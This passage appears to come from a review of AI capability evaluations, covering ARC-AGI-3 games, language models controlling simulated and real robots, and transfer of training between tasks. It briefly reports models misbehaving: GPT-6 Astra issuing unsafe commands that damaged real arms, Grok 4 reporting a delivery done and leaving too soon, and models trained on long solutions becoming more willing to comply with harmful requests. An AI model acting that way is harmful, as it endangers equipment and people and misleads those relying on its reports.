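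In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It wrote another to check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize did not directly compare these runs with people, who had neither these tools nor a notepad.

Other results suggest that turning a game into symbols helps. In June 2026, the company Tufa Labs won a prize for the best open-source entry. Its entry uses a small language model that stores the game as Python variables and plays by writing code (ARC Prize, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one public game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University that let it use code to search and process its record of the game. But on another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness, so access to code was not enough.

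Skill with symbols therefore probably contributed to Astra's success, at least with the Standard harness, where any fact missing from the notes was lost. But the evidence is indirect, because ARC Prize did not compare runs with and without the shorthand. No one outside OpenAI can see whether Astra also used a similar shorthand in the private reasoning behind its 99.9%.

Even if the notes were essential, good prose would not be a sign of this ability. A judge who rewarded clear, well-formed text would give a low mark to a string of abbreviations and coordinates. The notes were useful because they recorded the right facts and rules, which Astra had to discover by playing. GPT-5.5 wrote readable accounts of the same kind of game but lost.

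### Perception or discovery

Researchers disagree about how much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from reading the grid. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception is not the limiting factor, because the Duke harness let Claude Opus 4.6 do well on a game with the grid in its usual form. Battleday and colleagues think part of the difficulty is visual and that the underlying rules are simpler than those of their own games. They translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people. The same model had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release.

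Five games are a small sample, and a translation may point out which objects matter, which players would otherwise have to discover. Still, the result suggests that the low scores of March 2026 were not purely a failure to explore. Some models may have been able to find the rules but had trouble keeping track of them in a large grid.

The text games of *DiG-bench* remove this difficulty, and many of them were still hard for the models of summer 2026. Claude Opus 5 did best, winning 50 of the 70. Counting the best model's result for each game brings the total to 57, including 9 of the 20 games in the two hardest of the seven tiers. At least one person won every game on the first attempt.

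These people were not typical, since many were puzzle enthusiasts or came through academic contacts. The researchers encouraged them to use pen and paper, and some games took more than an hour. In most runs, the models had access to the full record of their moves, so forgetting is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Many games also had a creative mode that let players experiment without using up their limited steps.

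In one game, a player has to cross a triple barrier with a bridge that is too short. By experimenting in creative mode, the player can discover that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. The player then has to go back and carry that symbol to the barrier. Nothing in the level itself hints at this solution, so the player must set up a situation just to see what happens.

Success on ARC-AGI-3 did not guarantee success on *DiG-bench*. Prime Agent, a product built around Claude Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the two hardest tiers of *DiG-bench* it did no better than Claude Opus 5 in a basic harness.

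The tests ended on 11 August 2026, before Astra's release, and most models played each game only once. The tests show a gap between those models and the best human players, but a newer model may already have narrowed it.

### Noisy results and moving cameras

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level ends when the player reaches a state that the designers chose in advance. Scientists and shop managers often work without such predictable results or predefined goals.

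Determinism makes each observation much more informative. Suppose a slot machine pays out either 60% or 40% of the time, with both rates equally likely. One pull yields only about 0.03 bits of information about which rate is correct, compared with 1 bit for the button that split eight rules evenly. An agent has to pull many times to be reasonably sure, and it must not give up on a good machine after a few losses.

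Researchers study this problem with multi-armed bandits, sets of imaginary slot machines whose payout rates the player doesn't know. Every pull of an unfamiliar machine provides information but may mean missing a better payout elsewhere. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned in writing and was given a summary of the results so far. Allen Nie and colleagues later improved exploration by giving models guidance from a standard bandit algorithm or training them on its choices.

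These results are about old models and should not count against Astra. As in the newer results, what a model did with its experience depended heavily on how the software presented that experience. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is still weak evidence about bandit problems, because a player can win at ARC-AGI-3 without having to judge whether a bad result was just bad luck.

Prior training is another reason for caution. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that leading models had practised, intentionally or not, on many puzzles like those in the benchmark's two earlier versions. When Gemini 3 Deep Think solved one such puzzle, its reasoning used the puzzles' usual number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. Practice on similar games could raise a model's ARC-AGI-3 score without making it better at exploring anything else.

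To detect such preparation, ARC Prize compares scores on public and semi-private games. The comparison is hard to interpret because the original paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while the later testing policy describes them as harder.

The games also never require the player to aim a camera. The player receives the grid after every action, and it does not change until the player acts again. A robot looking for a cup in an unfamiliar room sees only part of the room at a time, so it has to decide where to turn, whether to look behind a box and when it has seen enough. Astra made such choices in the kitchen demonstration, but the demonstration is too limited to show how reliably it would make them elsewhere.

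## Language models in closed-loop control

An ARC-AGI-3 game does not change until the player acts, but a rolling ball keeps moving while a model decides how to respond. Robot tasks therefore test whether an agent can correct its actions in time, which the games do not test.

A robot can carry out commands in an open loop, without checking the results as it goes. In the first phase of Project Fetch, one team of volunteers told their robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. They had not noticed that the other team's table was less than five metres away. According to Ilie and colleagues, the organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

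In a closed loop, the controller measures the result of each action and uses it to choose the next one. A program that checked the distance ahead ten times a second and stopped the robot a metre short of any obstacle would have prevented the near miss. Corrections have to come fast enough to keep the system on target, so performance depends heavily on latency, the delay between an observation and the action that responds to it.

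### A falling pendulum

The usual textbook example is the inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod that pivots at its lower end, like a broom balanced on a hand. The further it tilts, the harder gravity pulls it over. If somebody releases it from rest at a small tilt θ₀, the tilt after t seconds is:

θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t / τ), with τ = √(L / g)

Here L is the length of the rod, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and cosh(x) is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) / 2, which soon grows almost exponentially. For a 1-metre rod, τ is about 0.32 seconds.

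A person takes roughly 0.2 seconds to react to something they see. In that time the pendulum's tilt grows by a factor of about 1.2, so 1 degree becomes 1.2 degrees, which is still easy to correct. After 2 seconds the formula gives a factor of about 260. The formula only holds for small angles, but a more exact calculation shows that the pendulum falls past the horizontal after about 1.7 seconds.

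Most language models would reply too late for closed-loop control. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gives rough response times from its logs. Without reasoning, a model usually took 2 to 8 seconds to answer a text message and 5 to 15 seconds if the message included one or two images. With a high level of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds.

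A very simple program can do the job instead. Many times a second, it measures the tilt θ and the speed θ′ at which the tilt is changing, then accelerates the pendulum back towards upright by:

correction = 26 × θ + 8 × θ′

Gravity accelerates the pendulum the other way by only about 9.8 × θ, so the first term more than cancels it. The second term slows the pendulum so it does not swing past upright. With this rule, a tilt of 1 degree shrinks to about 0.09 degrees within a second. But if the measurements are more than about 0.45 seconds old, no choice of the two numbers will keep the pendulum up. A model that needs 2 seconds to reply is too slow to apply the rule itself, but it can write a program beforehand that does.

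An evaluator can test a model on the same pendulum in two ways that would look the same in a video of the balanced pendulum. If the model writes the program, the test measures its knowledge of physics, its programming, and perhaps its ability to improve the two numbers after a failed attempt. A student could show most of this in a written exam. If the model chooses every push itself, it also has to read the situation correctly each time and respond quickly.

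### Anthropic's robot experiments

Berman and colleagues compared several such arrangements on the same robots. They tested twelve models, including six from Anthropic, which published the study, and others from its competitors OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The tasks came from three areas. Classic control included balancing an inverted pendulum and making a one-legged hopper move. Both tasks are common in training data, so the researchers added TwinFlipper, a new game based on pinball in which the player keeps a ball in the air with flippers. Locomotion and navigation used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with 12 joints and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29. In manipulation, a robotic arm with seven joints did kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. All the tasks ran in simulation, apart from some informal trials with a real Go2.

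The models could control the robots in up to four ways, depending on the task. In robotics, a policy is whatever turns a robot's observations into actions, usually a trained neural network.

| Type of control | What the model does | What controls the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Chooses each force or small movement | The model |
| Code | Writes a control program in Python | The program |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs the rewards and training for a new policy | The new policy |
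| Pretrained policy | Gives instructions to an existing policy, or corrects it | The existing policy, under the model's supervision |

The researchers paused the simulation while the model worked out each action in the classic control and legged robot tasks. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and models without reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The results therefore don't show that any of these models could balance a real robot by choosing each force, only what they might do if they could answer instantly. Because of the pauses, slow replies can't explain the failures in these simulations. The researchers did not pause the arm's simulation, because an arm on a fixed base doesn't fall over before the model responds.

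### Results by type of control

Most attempts with direct control failed. Opus 4.6 kept the four-legged robot balanced but could not make it stand up. In the arm tasks, success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed about 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or 4.1 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it.

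The models did better when they wrote a program to control the robot than when they controlled its motors directly. Programs by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to demonstrate stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good programs but were far behind at direct control, so an evaluator who tested only the programs would have missed the difference. No model's program got the humanoid to stand up, and Opus 4.6's never got the four-legged robot up when its starting positions included lying on its back.

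Training a new policy usually worked less well than writing a program, probably because it involves many connected decisions about rewards and training. The exception was TwinFlipper. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy there, although it did poorly with the other types of control.

Pretrained policies made the largest difference. When a pretrained policy handled walking, the models only had to set how fast the four-legged robot moved and turned. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40.

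For the arm, the researchers paired each language model with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that the VLA proposed. Every language model succeeded much more often this way than with direct control, but on the standard tasks every combination did worse than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often replaced movements that would have worked.

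Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all. Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them, though each model had only 36 trials. The language models therefore helped with tasks beyond the VLA's ability, but much of the success on familiar tasks came from the VLA's own training.

Berman and colleagues conclude that a robotics score depends as much on the robot's body and the type of control as on the model. *JustRUA* (2026) links this result to earlier evidence that interface design also changes what software agents can do. The models themselves still improved, with the overall score rising from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, mostly without changes to the robots or prompts. In classic control, newer Claude models usually did no better on the first attempt but learned much more from their failures.

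### Perception, reasoning and planning

To find out what caused the failures, the researchers changed the information the models received. One tool let a model move a small red cross over the gripper camera's view and ask which object was under it and how far away that object was. On ten of the arm tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A compass reading improved navigation for every model configuration tested. Coloured depth maps, which also contain distance information, made little difference. The models seem to have recognised most objects but had trouble locating them relative to the robot.

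Older models had more trouble reading the images. They did better when another model described the scene in words, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, presumably because the description left out spatial details they could use.

More reasoning usually had little effect, although it helps models a lot with mathematics. Mythos Preview was an exception in navigation, where its score rose from 40 with a low reasoning setting to 54 with the highest. On classic control, the newer models did worse with more reasoning, and Berman and colleagues suspect that the models overcomplicated simple problems.

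One navigation task tested planning separately from vision and response speed. The model received a map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera images, and had to write all the movement commands in advance. Models generally failed at first but improved with practice, and Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. Poor images or slow replies can't explain those failures.

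The trials with a real Go2 robot were too few to give reliable rates, but they show what the difficulties look like in an office. No model completed a loop around the hallways. Some steered the robot past an opening or wrongly concluded that it had turned into a corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it.

### Programming a robot dog and a drone

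In the first phase of Project Fetch, eight Anthropic employees worked for one day in two randomly chosen teams of four. The team that could use Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and move it, but not bring it back.

Part of the difference came from connecting to the robot, where the team without Claude believed incorrect information it found online, rejected the easiest method and eventually needed a hint. With only two teams, the experiment cannot show how much of the advantage came from Claude and how much from the people.

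In the second phase, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team and was far faster at the programming tasks than either team. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude. Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks involved designing low-level control of the robot's movements, so the speed is mainly evidence of skill at programming and connecting to unfamiliar hardware.

Opus 4.7 still did not get the ball back to the start. Its program ran on its own during the attempt, so the model's response time does not explain the failure. The program's weak point seems to have been its rule for adjusting each push when the ball rolled off course. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could succeed with more time and better supporting software, but had not tested this.

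Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes a similar test with a drone. The model must write software that flies the drone through an office, finds a person from a photograph and follows them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and used coding agents to help write a reference solution for each. Andon Labs ran the tests itself and did not give Anthropic access to them, which makes the results more independent than those of Project Fetch.

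Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, matched the reference solution on four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulations, but on only three on average. It failed to build an accurate 3D model of the office from video. On the real drone, its software followed a person more closely than the reference solution did. Following someone takes continual correction, so the software could evidently control the drone in a closed loop. It also flew the drone into a wall, which it had mistaken for a doorway because its map was wrong.

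### Errands with a wheeled robot

Butter-Bench removes nearly all the difficulty of controlling motors. The robot has wheels and no arms, and the model gives it simple commands such as driving a set distance, taking a photo or going to a point on a map. Sharrock and colleagues tested each model five times on each of six tasks. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface without seeing the rooms beforehand.

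| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one contains butter | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 0% | 100% |
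| **Average** | **40%** | **27%** | **95%** |

The models finished their successful runs faster than people did, so slow replies cannot explain these results. The models often moved too soon. Grok 4, for example, returned to its charger six seconds after reporting that it had delivered the butter, before anyone could have taken it. No model detected when the recipient was missing. In the route task, models often chose points on a straight line to the goal, even when walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 60%, but the researchers attributed this to luck, since repeated failed attempts happened to push the robot around a corner.

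Google trained Gemini ER 1.5 specifically for reasoning about robots, and Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training did not improve the score. The evidence is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of its 30 runs and Gemini ER 1.5 in 8, a small difference, and Google did not say which model it started from. Gemini ER 1.5 responds about as quickly as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the training may have improved a weaker model without bringing it up to the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models date from 2025, and their scores should not be used as estimates for the models of late 2026.

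### Programs with and without prebuilt functions

Most robot programs rely on functions that somebody else wrote. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) tested how much such functions contribute to a model's success. Twelve models wrote Python programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other.

In the easier versions, the model could call a single function that handled much of the process of finding and lifting an object. In the harder versions, it had only basic functions, such as one that outlines an object in an image and one that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. Average success fell steadily as the researchers removed the ready-made functions. A good result with ready-made functions can therefore reflect their engineers' work as much as the model's ability.

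When the models had only the basic functions and one attempt, none matched the 88.5% success rate of programs written by people. The programmers were seven of the paper's authors, all with at least two years of experience programming robots, and they could test and correct their programs before the final trials. The comparison therefore makes the models look worse than a test under equal conditions would.

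Feedback reduced the gap, and most models did better when they could read error messages and printed results and then write another program. Adding camera images to this feedback worsened their performance, but adding a written description of what had changed in the scene improved it. Gemini 3 Pro did better with basic functions and these descriptions than with ready-made functions and a single attempt. This closed loop is slow because the model receives the result only after each program has finished.

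Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, an agent that writes several candidate programs at every turn and reuses functions from earlier successes. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, though unlike those programs, it could make corrections during a trial.

Language ability seems to help when an instruction changes. In one set of tests, researchers changed familiar instructions so that the robot had to move a different object. CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 14 to 18% of these attempts, while the best of three VLAs succeeded in no more than 1%. When the researchers instead moved the objects to new positions, the same VLA did better than CaP-Agent0 in two of three groups of tasks.

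A model does not need broad ability to do well on a narrow task. Fu and colleagues trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model by trial and error in simulation. Its success rate at lifting a cube with a real robot arm rose from 24% to 84%, close to the 92% achieved by a program that a human expert wrote.

In a small comparison on a mobile robot, *MobiAgent* (2026), which introduces a competing system, found that CaP-X reliably reached the object but often failed to pick it up.

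### Isola's argument and the newest models

Researchers had objected that language models reacted too slowly, understood space poorly and knew too little about physical cause and effect to control robots. In *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), Isola argued that newer models such as Fable and GPT-6 Astra are overcoming these limits. Such a model runs in a data centre and does not need tuning to one kind of robot, so a software update could make any robot with an internet connection much more capable.

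He still sees two important problems. The models take a long time between commands, partly because of internet delays, and they may be less reliable than established robot systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. He also says that language models still perform far worse than systems built for a particular robot.

A benchmark test published the same month supports part of this argument. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose the movements of a simulated two-armed robot in 42 tasks. The researchers came from universities and the groups behind the benchmark, not from OpenAI. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. The earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% with the same control software. The comparison with the robot policies slightly favours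 Astra, because it received a written description of each task and they did not.

Astra's lead came from particular kinds of task:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits to make the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
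| Play a matching tile in a game | 0% | 90% |

The last two rows show a gap between knowing what to do and doing it. In a recorded attempt at the tile game, Astra chose the correct tile, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. With the tubes, it used active sensing, moving the camera on its other arm to look behind the tube it was holding. The instructions had suggested this, and it never led to a success. Astra also missed an object on a moving conveyor belt. It received new images only after each movement had finished, so the failure may come from the interface as well as the model's judgement.

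Zhang and colleagues also began tests on real arms but stopped after 33 recorded trials because Astra kept giving unsafe commands that damaged the equipment.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, ran a larger test on real hardware. They had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control a two-armed robot in six tasks, with 20 attempts per task for each configuration and a limit of 40 actions. Because few attempts succeeded completely, they gave credit for partial progress, such as putting two of three objects into a safe. The strongest models averaged 45% to 48%.

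The models usually identified the right next step and a way to recover from a mistake, but many ran out of actions before finishing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its attempts to grasp an object, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The stronger models were also better at checking their work. The gripper's sensor gave the same reading when it pinched the thin wall of a bowl as when it held nothing. The stronger models tried lifting the bowl to check their grip, while weaker models often relied on the sensor and let go of a bowl they had already grasped. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and none of the four weaker ones did so in more than 25%.

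The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. This trend cannot continue for long on the same test, because a score near 48% can double only once more. GPT-6 Astra graded all the recordings, including its own.

The setup strongly affected these results. In one task, the robot had to stand bottles upright, but the researchers had placed them so far away that the arms were almost fully extended, and the software limited how far the grippers could tilt. Across 180 attempts with each model's best configuration, the robot stood one bottle upright only six times and never stood up two. In RoboCurve's earlier test, Astra had stood up all three bottles in every one of ten attempts with modified software. Leet and colleagues also describe a study by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could write programs as well as give direct commands. It succeeded at least 80% of the time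 in seven of eight task versions, but an attempt could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) likewise finds that broader tests have exposed problems with reliability, time and cost.

The most favourable result comes from a system that uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that scored below 50% in the test by Leet and colleagues. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the system succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts at twelve real tasks, while two trained robot policies succeeded in 49 and 30. Only the Opus system could recover from robot errors, but it still succeeded in 94 attempts without that advantage. Leet and colleagues used different tasks, so the two scores are not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from the software around the model and how much from easier tasks.

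## What task-transfer tests can show

A task-transfer test measures whether an ability that a model shows on one task carries over to another, while changing as little as possible between the two. Two robot tests of the same model can give very different scores, but if both the tasks and the software differ, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

Transfer is the effect of ability or training in one task on performance in another. Near transfer is to a similar task, as when someone who can drive a car drives a van. Far transfer is to a dissimilar task, as when chess lessons improve a child's arithmetic. Researchers haven't agreed on a boundary between the two, so a claim of transfer is clearer if it includes how the tasks differ. When a model moves from algebra questions to geometry questions, the content changes but the form is familiar. When it moves from algebra questions to steering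 a boat, the observations, actions and time available also change.

### Prediction and training

Researchers ask two different questions about transfer: whether scores on one task predict scores on another across many models, and whether training a model on one task improves its performance on another.

If models with high mathematics scores also have high law scores, a buyer can use one score to predict the other, as with the common factor in benchmark scores. But extra mathematics training might not raise a model's law score, because both scores may have risen when developers used more training text. Conversely, mathematics training might add five points to every model's law score even though mathematics scores barely predict law scores, because developers differ much more in how much legal text they use.

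To measure the effect of training, researchers can divide the gain on the task they test (the target) by the gain on the task they trained (the source):

transfer ratio = gain on the target / gain on the source

If training raises the source score from 40 to 70 and the target score from 50 to 53, the gains are 30 and 3 points, and the ratio of target gain to source gain is 0.1. The ratio is negative if the target score falls.

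The ratio can mislead unless both gains are reported with it. If the source score rises by 1 point and the target score by 3, the ratio is 3, although both gains are small. Points on different tests are also not equivalent, since a gain of 3 points on a very hard test may be a bigger improvement than 30 on an easy one. A small target gain also makes the ratio uncertain. If the source gain is 30 points and the target gain is 3, the ratio is 0.1, but a margin of error of 4 points on the target gain alone means it could be anything from about −0.03 to 0.23.

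### Altering a familiar task

One simple test design, which needs no training, is to take a task that models do well, change a rule or detail so that a memorised answer would be wrong, and compare the scores. Well-known examples from 2024 include arithmetic in unusual number bases and GSM-Symbolic, which changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. One version of GSM-Symbolic added an irrelevant remark to each problem, and the accuracy of some models, which are now old, fell by more than 60 percentage points.

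Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested the physics literacy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in worlds with different physical laws. In one invented world, force is proportional to speed rather than acceleration, so a cart moves only while somebody pushes it. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

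Each run had four stages. The model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in the world and inferred the rules. It then restated the rules in a usable form, predicted quantities in new situations, and reviewed its own work for errors. Each stage began in a new session that contained only the text from earlier stages. A run passed only if the model passed the first three stages.

The models together passed 6 of 15 runs in the force-and-speed world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they went back to ordinary physics. A grader who looked only for a sensible explanation and the right direction would have missed these errors. In every world, the model's review reported no error in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

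The pass rule is so strict that a model with a 74% chance of passing each of three independent stages would pass only 40% of runs, the same share as in the first two worlds. The study is also small and has a single author.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether language models could succeed at altered tasks. "Stochastic parrot" is a nickname for a system that only strings words together according to how often they occur together in its training text. The researchers described invented languages to the models without giving examples of the correct output, which would be very unlikely in ordinary writing. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five setups based on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama.

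One rule required a second, irrelevant verb beside each ordinary verb, marked with the letters "qw". All five setups produced such pairs. When the instructions stressed that the second verb should have an unrelated meaning, the verbs in each pair became less similar.

In another test, the prompt contained a list of rare letter pairs. Models might repeat the pairs because they had just read them, so the researchers compared two instructions. One asked for an ordinary English story despite the list, and the other asked for a story in a language built from the listed pairs. Four of the five setups used the pairs reliably more often when the instruction called for them. The exception was Llama, a base model not trained to follow instructions.

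Some models also produced exactly correct translations into a system that shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions beyond surface patterns, but they do not claim that models understand language as people do. This limited conclusion is reasonable because several of the tests set a low bar, such as requiring only that an output be closer to the correct translation than a random string would be.

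The two studies are compatible, because a model may be able to follow an unfamiliar rule and still revert to a familiar one partway through a calculation.

### A control for difficulty

A lower score on an altered task does not prove that the model had memorised the original, because the altered version may be harder for everyone. Evaluators can check this by giving both versions to people. Suppose they get these results:

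| | Familiar task | Altered task | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| People | 95 | 85 | 10 |

On the altered version, the model's score fell 30 points and people's scores fell 10. If the human fall measures how much harder the altered version is, 20 points of the model's fall remain unexplained. Without the human results, an evaluator might have attributed all 30 points to memorisation.

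Even the 20-point difference depends on the scale. The model's odds of a correct answer fell from 9:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of six, while people's odds fell from 19:1 to about 5.7:1, a factor of about 3.4. The model still lost more, but the alteration clearly affected people as well. The comparison also can't show what caused the remaining difference. The model may have relied on memorised answers, or the new wording may have confused it in a way that it did not confuse people.

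Zhang's pass rates are for models alone, so nobody can make this subtraction for them. Many readers would also find it hard to calculate in a world where force is proportional to speed.

### Training on one subject and testing others

Researchers use the transfer ratio in experiments where they train a model on one subject and test it on others before and after. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

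They tested the copies on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science questions, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The table gives the average score in each group:

| Tasks | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
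| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that average give 51.0.)

For other reasoning tasks, the transfer ratio was about 0.7 with fine-tuning and 0.8 with reinforcement learning. For tasks that need little reasoning, the ratios were about −1.1 and 0.3. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found the same advantage for reinforcement learning.

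Much of the transfer to other reasoning came from a single planning benchmark, on which the untrained model scored 10.7. Fine-tuning raised this to 68.6 and reinforcement learning to 65.4. Without that benchmark, the ratios for other reasoning fall to about 0.04 for fine-tuning and 0.4 for reinforcement learning. Gains that large after mathematics training could mean the untrained model often failed to answer in the required format.

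The same benchmark distorted the study's transfer index, which divides average percentage gains instead of gains in points. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, improved by less than 5 points in mathematics. Its transfer index was 741.5%, compared with 79.6% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, mainly because the third copy's planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3.

### Longer training and better examples

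In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had stopped fine-tuning too soon. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, transfer was weak, much as Huan's group had found. Scores in other subjects typically fell at first, then recovered and rose above their starting level. After eight passes, the score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and the programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%. Testing the model early would have shown little transfer, or even harm.

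The subject of the training data mattered less than one might expect. Training a copy on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, also raised its science score to 53.0% and its programming score to 43.8%. The solutions included trying an approach, checking it and going back after a mistake, and Ren and colleagues think these habits carried over. Weaker models gained less and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better. Training on long solutions also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

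Some of the disagreement with Huan's group may come from the tests themselves. Both groups used HaluEval, a test of truthfulness. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the score from 35.7 to 2.3 in Huan's study but raised it from 54.7% to 72.8% in Ren's. Both groups started with the same model, but its scores differed by 19 points before fine-tuning, so the groups must have run or scored the test differently.

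Other work also disputes that reinforcement learning generally transfers better than supervised fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning transfers as well or better when the data is suitable. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on solutions from two sources, with the total number of solutions matched, transferred better than reinforcement learning. The training method alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's improvement will transfer.

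### Training on games

Games look like a stronger test of far transfer, because noughts and crosses has little obvious connection with algebra. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves, with the result of each game as the only training signal. The base model Qwen3-4B's average score on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained only on poker reached 43.4, while one trained to imitate a stronger model's play in all three games reached 39.7.

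The researchers found similar steps in the models' game play and mathematics, such as splitting a problem into cases or calculating an expected value. This is good evidence that something useful transferred, but some of it may not have been strategic skill. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. Some of the base model's larger gain may have come from learning to work through a question and give a clear answer, which many kinds of training could teach.

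*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained the same Qwen model on records in which a search program had ranked the possible moves. The model's win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. However, *SPIRAL* reports scores for the untrained model that average 32.4 on what appear to be the same six benchmarks. The two papers' starting scores differ by about 8 points, which is large compared with the 12.5-point gain.

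Transfer from games also depends on what the model learns from them. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that models rewarded only for the final result learn tricks that work in one game. It proposes giving more weight in training to reasoning that could be useful elsewhere.

These target tasks are all close to written problems. Countdown and graduate science differ in subject, but in both a model does better if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The gains do not show that the same training would help with physical tasks, such as catching a ball.

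### Training in people

Evidence that one ability predicts another does not show that training the first will improve the second. For example, people who can hold more items in mind tend to reason better, so a memory test helps predict reasoning, but practicing memory tasks does little to improve reasoning.

In an experiment published in 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon had a student practise repeating lists of digits for about 230 hours. He improved from 7 digits to 79, partly by treating groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. His method depended on numbers, so a small change of material removed the benefit.

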